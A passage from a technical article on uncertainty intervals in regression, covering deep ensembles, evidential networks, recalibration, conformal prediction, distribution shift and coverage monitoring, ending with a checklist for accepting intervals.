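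| Buildings in rural Austria | 81% | 84% (57%) | 85% (69%) |

Feature density identified nearly all the unfamiliar cases in the synthetic images, and the intervals for the remaining cases had about the right coverage. On the real images, it rejected up to a third of the cases with little benefit. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of what is familiar, but leave the question open.

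Rejecting the hearts with the highest spread lowered coverage from 80% to 76%. High spread also means wide intervals, which may have contained the true value more often than the narrow ones. The catalyst screening by Gruich and colleagues had the same problem. Rejecting cases with high spread can therefore reduce the average error while lowering coverage.

Unfamiliar inputs can also be detected when the intervals miss the true values. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how fast language models run on different computers, and reports results for five configurations outside the measured range. The prediction intervals contained none of the five true values, but a separate measure of distance from the training data marked all five as unreliable. Five cases are too few to show how reliable this detection is in general.

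### Recent regression tests and the lack of evidential ones

The newest results agree with the image tests. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods on seven engineering data sets, first without shift and then under increasingly severe shifts. Without shift, deep ensembles averaged 96% coverage, with at least 92% on every data set. Coverage declined across the methods under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift. At the most severe level, no method that had to make a prediction for every case kept its nominal coverage. Coverage can drop just as badly when a whole data source is left out of training. *SteelAgent* (2026) tested 90% intervals for the strength of steel, using gradient boosting, which combines many simple models, rather than neural networks. On a source left out of training, coverage was 52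 percentage points below the 90% target.

There is much less evidence for evidential regression. The Ovadia, Kompa, Gustafsson and Seligmann papers all left it out. Tan and colleagues included it in their ammonia test, where the ensemble did better, but that test mostly measured how well the uncertainties ranked the errors. Coverage measured on shifted data therefore provides little support for the claim that evidential intervals are too wide, or for the claim that they widen enough to be safe.

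With α and β fixed, an evidential network's total variance is proportional to 1 + 1/ν, where ν is the evidence for the mean. If errors double on unfamiliar inputs, the variance has to quadruple for the intervals to widen in proportion. A ν of 9 on familiar inputs would then have to fall to 0.29 on unfamiliar ones, and a ν of 0.028 to 0.007. Nothing in training on familiar data requires either change, and the toy curve showed that the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can depend heavily on λ.

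## Correcting the width after training

Recalibration adjusts the widths of the intervals without changing the trained networks, using held-out cases whose true values are known. The correction can range from a single number to a flexible function. An alternative is to change the training so that the intervals need less correction afterwards. All the corrections assume that the networks' errors in use will resemble their errors on the held-out cases.

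### One factor for every interval

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same number s. For n held-out cases with errors e_i and predicted deviations σ_i, the average negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

(1/n) Σ [ log(sσ_i) + e_i² / (2s²σ_i²) ].

Its derivative with respect to s is zero when

s² = (1/n) Σ e_i² / σ_i².

The best factor for Gaussian intervals is therefore the square root of the mean squared standardised error. The ensemble in the earlier worked example had an expected squared error of 1.30 but a spread of only 0.20, so its factor is √(1.30/0.20) = 2.55. The evidential network on the toy curve had a noise variance of 9 and a predicted variance of 18, so its factor is √(9/18) = 0.71. The formula corrects the width in either direction, so the user doesn't need to know in advance whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide.

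The factor of 2.55 is calculated for a spread of 0.20 at every input. With only five networks, the spread also varies by chance, and where it is very small the squared standardised error is very large. If the deviations are Gaussian, the factor is 3.6 instead. The corrected 95% intervals then cover 95% of new observations, but the 50% intervals cover 61%. The evidential factor has a similar limitation because it is meant for a Gaussian interval. With a factor of 0.71, the network's 50% Student-t interval with α = 2 would cover only 40% of new observations.

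Estimating a single scaling factor takes little data. If the errors are Gaussian, the factor's relative standard error is about 1/√(2n), or 10% for 50 held-out cases and 3% for 500. However, a few extreme cases can distort the estimate. In the forest study, the mean-variance ensemble's standardised errors had a standard deviation of 1.76, although its one-standard-deviation intervals already covered slightly more than 68% of cases. Scaling by about 1.76 would have widened every interval because of a few large misses.

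Evidential networks can have the opposite problem when α is close to 1 for some inputs. Suppose half of the predicted standard deviations are correct and the other half are thousands of times too large. The oversized ones add almost nothing to the average, so the factor is √0.5 = 0.71. Scaling by this factor narrows the correct 90% intervals so that they cover only 76% of outcomes, and it leaves the others far too wide.

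A single factor also cannot correct widths that are wrong by different amounts in different groups of cases. The model described earlier predicted standard deviations of 0.8 for half of the cases and 1.5 for the rest, when all errors had a standard deviation of 1. Its factor is 1.00, so the correction leaves the intervals too narrow for the first half and too wide for the rest.

### Average first, then correct

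An ensemble's intervals can be corrected for each network separately or after the predictions are combined. If each network is corrected separately, averaging makes the combined intervals too wide because of the 2S effect described earlier. In the worked example, they would still have to be multiplied by √(1.30/1.70) = 0.87.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* measured the same effect in classification, using networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and corrected by temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number. The correction reduced the expected calibration error of single networks from 9.8 percentage points to 2.1. An ensemble of the corrected networks had an error of 13.2 points, compared with 5.9 for an ensemble with no correction. Averaging the uncorrected networks' predictions first and then correcting the result reduced the error to 3.4 points.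 *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* also concludes that the correction should be fitted to the ensemble's prediction.

One can also search for a single temperature that calibrates the ensemble when applied to every network before averaging. This worked about as well but left the individual networks slightly overconfident, as one would expect from the 2S result.

The experiments also suggest that a one-number correction can be fitted on as few as 50 cases. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 950 of their 1,000 labelled images for training and the other 50 to fit the temperature. They repeated the correction with 50 different sets of 50 images, and averaging the networks' predictions before correcting them still did better than correcting each network separately. Methods with more adjustable numbers overfitted such small sets.

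### Isotonic recalibration

A factor can't correct a distribution of the wrong shape. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* proposes a correction that can, and it works on the predicted quantiles:

1. For each held-out case, calculate the probability that the model gave to values at or below the true one.
2. For each probability p, find the share of held-out cases for which this number is at most p.
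3. Fit a function R(p) to these shares by isotonic regression, which allows any shape as long as the function never decreases.
4. Replace each predicted cumulative distribution F(y) by R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 true values fall below their predicted 95% quantiles, the method relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles. The new 90% interval runs between the quantiles relabeled as 5% and 95%. For a Gaussian model whose predicted standard deviations are half the correct size, these were originally the 0.05% and 99.95% quantiles.

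Because R adjusts each side of the interval separately, it can also correct bias. If every prediction is too low by one predicted standard deviation, R moves the whole interval up by that amount, whereas a single scaling factor would widen it on both sides.

The extra flexibility takes more data. With 100 held-out cases, each end of a 90% interval depends on about five cases. When data are scarce, a proposed alternative is to divide them into several parts, train one model without each part, correct each model on the part it hasn't seen, and average the corrected distributions. If the models differ, though, averaging makes the intervals wider again, as it does with calibrated ensemble members.

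The method was tested on eight data sets with between 194 and 8,192 examples. Calibration error was measured as the sum of squared gaps between the one-sided curve and the diagonal. Recalibration reduced this error on all eight data sets for an approximate Bayesian neural network, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on data about cars. For Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six and rose slightly on two. The recalibrated network also had a lower error than a deep ensemble on every data set, but the ensemble had not been recalibrated. The comparison therefore supports recalibration, but is only weak evidence about which model gives better intervals when both are recalibrated.

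R is the same function for all inputs, so it too can give the right coverage on average while the intervals are wrong in each group. Fitting R to how often errors of each size occur can calibrate even a model that doesn't estimate uncertainty, in which case all intervals have the same width.

### A different factor for each predicted width

Busk and colleagues also use isotonic regression, but they fit it to the squared errors. Their function takes the ensemble's predicted variance and returns a scale factor for it, so it can correct narrow and wide intervals differently. In the example with predicted deviations of 0.8 and 1.5, both groups have errors with a standard deviation of 1, so such a function would rescale both deviations to 1 and give every case the correct width.

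The function can also account for noise that a spread-only ensemble omits, because it can scale narrow intervals by a large factor and wide intervals by a smaller one.

Busk and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of five networks that predict molecular energies and forces. They used two datasets, ANI-1x, which contains about 5 million geometries of organic molecules, and Transition1x, which contains 9.6 million geometries on and around the paths of chemical reactions. The table shows the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) for mean-variance ensembles.

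| Prediction | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x, energies | 0.265 | 0.060 |
| ANI-1x, forces | 0.296 | 0.009 |
| Transition1x, energies | 0.334 | 0.091 |
| Transition1x, forces | 0.450 | 0.065 |

These are large improvements, although the ENCE doesn't show whether the original intervals were too narrow or too wide. After correction, the root-mean-square standardised error for Transition1x forces was about 0.94, so those intervals were slightly too wide. Corrected spread-only ensembles did nearly as well on ANI-1x and better on Transition1x forces, where their ENCE was 0.029. So on nearly noise-free data, a flexible correction can make up for most of the uncertainty that the spread doesn't capture.

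The ANI-1x validation set was unusually large, at about 5% of the data, or roughly 250,000 geometries. It was also used to decide when to stop training. This matters little at that size, but with only a few hundred cases it could make the correction too optimistic.

A non-decreasing function cannot reverse the order of the predicted widths, however much data it is fitted to. Suppose the cases with a predicted standard deviation of 0.8 have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, and those with a predicted 1.5 have errors with 0.8. The best non-decreasing function gives both groups the same pooled value, 1.20, so the 90% intervals cover 81% of the first group and 99% of the second.

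The function also takes only the predicted variance as input. On Transition1x, the corrected intervals were too narrow for low-energy geometries and too wide for high-energy ones. Busk and colleagues note that scaling can't fix this. They suspect the data split caused it, because the training, validation and test sets contained different chemical formulas and had noticeably different energies.

### Split conformal prediction

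Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming that errors are Gaussian or that the model's variance is correct. With widths that vary between inputs, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside n cases for calibration.
2. Divide the absolute error of each calibration case by its predicted standard deviation.
3. Sort these scaled errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, for a 90% interval.
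4. For a new input, multiply its predicted standard deviation by that number and extend the interval by the result on either side of the prediction.

For a 90% interval with 99 calibration cases, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the interval uses the 90th smallest scaled error. The new case's scaled error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the calibration errors, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest. The new observation therefore has a 90% probability of falling inside the interval. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases and a 99% interval at least 99, because with fewer, the required position would be past the end of the list.

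The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Independent draws from the same source meet this requirement, but measurements that drift over time and cases from a new hospital don't.

Dewolf and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a user could easily get 86% or 94%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

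It also does not extend to individual inputs or particular groups of cases. Calibrating each group separately solves this for groups chosen in advance, but each group then needs its own calibration cases.

Dewolf and colleagues applied conformal prediction to ensembles of five mean-variance networks at a nominal level of 90%, using ten data sets and 50 random splits of each. The uncorrected ensembles trained on all the training data, while the corrected ones trained on half and used the other half for calibration. Interval widths are in standard deviations of the target.

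| Data set | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 92.8% | 89.3% | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Ship propulsion | 99.5% | 90.0% | 1.92 | 1.51 |
| Power plant | 94.0% | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Simulated robot arm | 94.8% | 90.2% | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| Residential buildings | 95.9% | 90.9% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Crime | 94.0% | 90.8% | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| Facebook comments | 96.0% | 90.1% | – | – |
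| Blog comments | 95.9% | 90.0% | – | – |
| City traffic | 88.4% | 89.8% | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| School achievement | 90.1% | 90.2% | 2.96 | 3.03 |

The uncorrected intervals were too wide on eight of the ten data sets, about right on school achievement, and slightly too narrow on city traffic. These results are strong evidence that deep ensembles are not generally overconfident, at least when they include a noise variance and the test data resemble the training data.

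After correction, coverage was within about a percentage point of 90% everywhere. On several data sets the intervals became wider even though their coverage fell, because the training set was smaller. On the robot arm, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 93% to 70%, so its typical error roughly doubled. Dewolf and colleagues also tried using 75% of the available data for training and 25% for calibration, which made the intervals 7% narrower on average without a significant change in coverage. Calibrating on the training data itself avoided the split, but coverage then fell sharply for some models.

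Intervals with correct coverage were also not always useful. On the ship data, the corrected ensemble and an ordinary network with one constant conformal width both covered 90%, but the ensemble's intervals were four times as wide (1.51 against 0.37) because its predictions were less accurate. On the two sets of online comments, which contain extreme outliers, the average widths were too large to be meaningful even after correction.

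The method can correct large errors in width. Dropout intervals that used only the spread of 50 predictions covered 31% of the school data before correction and 91% after it. Their average width rose from 0.75 to 3.10. An interval that ignored the inputs would have needed a width of about 3.24, so the corrected width accurately reflected how little the model could predict.

### Training the spread to match the errors

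If training produces the right widths, little correction is needed. Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* on networks that predict energies and forces. The members of a shallow ensemble share everything except their final layer, so running them takes little compute. They are trained together on the Gaussian likelihood, with the spread of their predictions as its variance. Where the errors are large, more disagreement among the members lowers the loss.

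When the likelihood covered both energies and forces, the best scale factors after training were between 1.0 and 1.2 for forces and between 0.6 and 1.0 for energies. Schäfer and colleagues describe the factors as consistently close to 1. The exception is the factor of 0.6 for the energies of an ionic liquid, where the predicted deviations were about two-thirds too large.

Training only the energy uncertainty was not enough to make the force uncertainties accurate. The table gives a relative score for the force uncertainties from three versions of the shallow ensemble. A score of 0 means they are no better than using the overall error as the uncertainty for every force, and 100 means that each uncertainty equals the actual error in that force.

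| Material | Energy likelihood, energy factor applied to forces | Energy likelihood, separate force factor | Energy and force likelihood, separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small peptide | 9.7 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Water | 8.6 | 15.9 | 43.8 |
| Barium titanate | −640.4 | 45.1 | 69.3 |
| Ionic liquid | −597.6 | −41.6 | 59.6 |
| Amorphous carbon | −33.6 | −9.4 | 5.4 |

A separate factor for forces corrected the intervals for barium titanate but not for the ionic liquid. In the ionic liquid, the intervals were much too narrow for boron and fluorine atoms and about right for the others. A factor large enough for the fluorine atoms would have made the rest too wide. Including forces in the likelihood removed the difference between elements, but it worsened the score for barium titanate's energies, which fell from 73.8 to 21.4.

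Another experiment shows why some errors can't be corrected at the output. Schäfer and colleagues derived an ensemble of final layers from a network trained on squared error. On the ionic liquid, the ensemble's uncertainty stayed low for some low-density structures with very large errors. Retraining only the final layers made the energy score worse, at −137.6, while retraining the whole network raised it to 65.6. The original network probably represented the unusual structures almost exactly like ordinary ones, so no final layer could separate them. A correction that uses only the predicted width has even less information.

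Training a 32-member ensemble with a force likelihood took about 3, 7 or 17 times as long as training a single model, depending on the network design. A faster procedure trains the ensemble with an energy likelihood first, then fine-tunes all its weights with both likelihoods. This gave similar results on most materials. It cut training time by up to 96%, but saved no time for the smallest network on the peptide. These results come from five materials, with three training runs for each, and from ensembles whose members share weights, unlike the separately trained networks of an ordinary deep ensemble.

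### When the data change

Every correction is fitted to a relation between the model's output and its errors, and distribution shift can change that relation. If errors double while the predicted standard deviations stay the same, a perfectly corrected 90% Gaussian interval covers only 59% of outcomes. Conformal prediction also loses its coverage guarantee under distribution shift. In the image tests by Gustafsson and colleagues, the corrected intervals lost coverage under shift too.

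More flexible corrections can go wrong in additional ways. Suppose isotonic recalibration has moved every interval up by one standard deviation because the held-out predictions were too low. If predictions on new data are too high by the same amount, the uncorrected 90% intervals would cover 74% of the true values and the corrected ones only 36%. A function like Busk and colleagues' is fitted only up to the largest predicted variance in the held-out set. If it returns a constant variance above that, the intervals stop widening when inputs become unfamiliar.

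Shift can make corrected intervals too wide as well. For the ionic liquid, Schäfer and colleagues at first used training and test structures from different simulations. The training structures covered many temperatures and densities, while the test structures came from one temperature and a fixed volume. Factors chosen on the validation data made the test intervals systematically too wide. The researchers avoided this by reshuffling the data, but a user whose new data really do differ can't do that.

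A correction can still work after a moderate change in the data. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, a corrected ensemble had a calibration error of 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, compared with 15.1 for the uncorrected ensemble. The only way to know whether a correction still works is to keep collecting true values and comparing them with the predictions.

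One workable way to monitor 90% intervals is to periodically obtain the true values for 100 random cases and count the misses, meaning the values that fall outside their intervals. About 10 are expected. Seventeen or more misses occur in only 2% of such samples if coverage really is 90%, but in 81% if coverage has fallen to 80%. Four or fewer misses suggest that the intervals have become too wide. With both limits in place, about one sample in 23 raises a false alarm, so an alarm should lead to a second sample before anyone changes the model.

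The sample has to be random, because coverage on only the candidates that a laboratory found promising or uncertain can differ greatly from coverage on all predictions, as it did in the catalyst screening. When true values arrive months late, a rise in the average predicted width or in the number of unfamiliar inputs can give an earlier warning, though neither measures coverage.

### A checklist for accepting an interval

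1. **Variance:** State which variance the interval uses. For noisy data, an ensemble needs its noise variance as well as its spread, and an evidential network needs its full predicted distribution.
2. **Separate data:** Use different cases for training, for correcting the widths and for the final test. Correct an ensemble after averaging.
3. **Coverage:** Test at least 500 independent cases at more than one level. With 500 cases, coverage should be within about 4.5 points of nominal at the 50% level and 2.7 points at the 90% level.
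4. **Groups:** Repeat the test for narrow and wide intervals separately, and for the kinds of case that matter in use. With 100 cases in a group, a 90% interval should cover between 84% and 96%.
5. **Width:** Compare the average width with that of a constant interval around the same predictions. If the varying widths are neither narrower on average nor better within groups, use the constant one.
6. **Shift:** Test on a source, period or class of cases left out of training and correction, and don't rely on the stated level for inputs unlike any tested.
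7. **Monitoring:** Before the model goes into use, decide how many true values to collect, how often, and how many misses will trigger a review.
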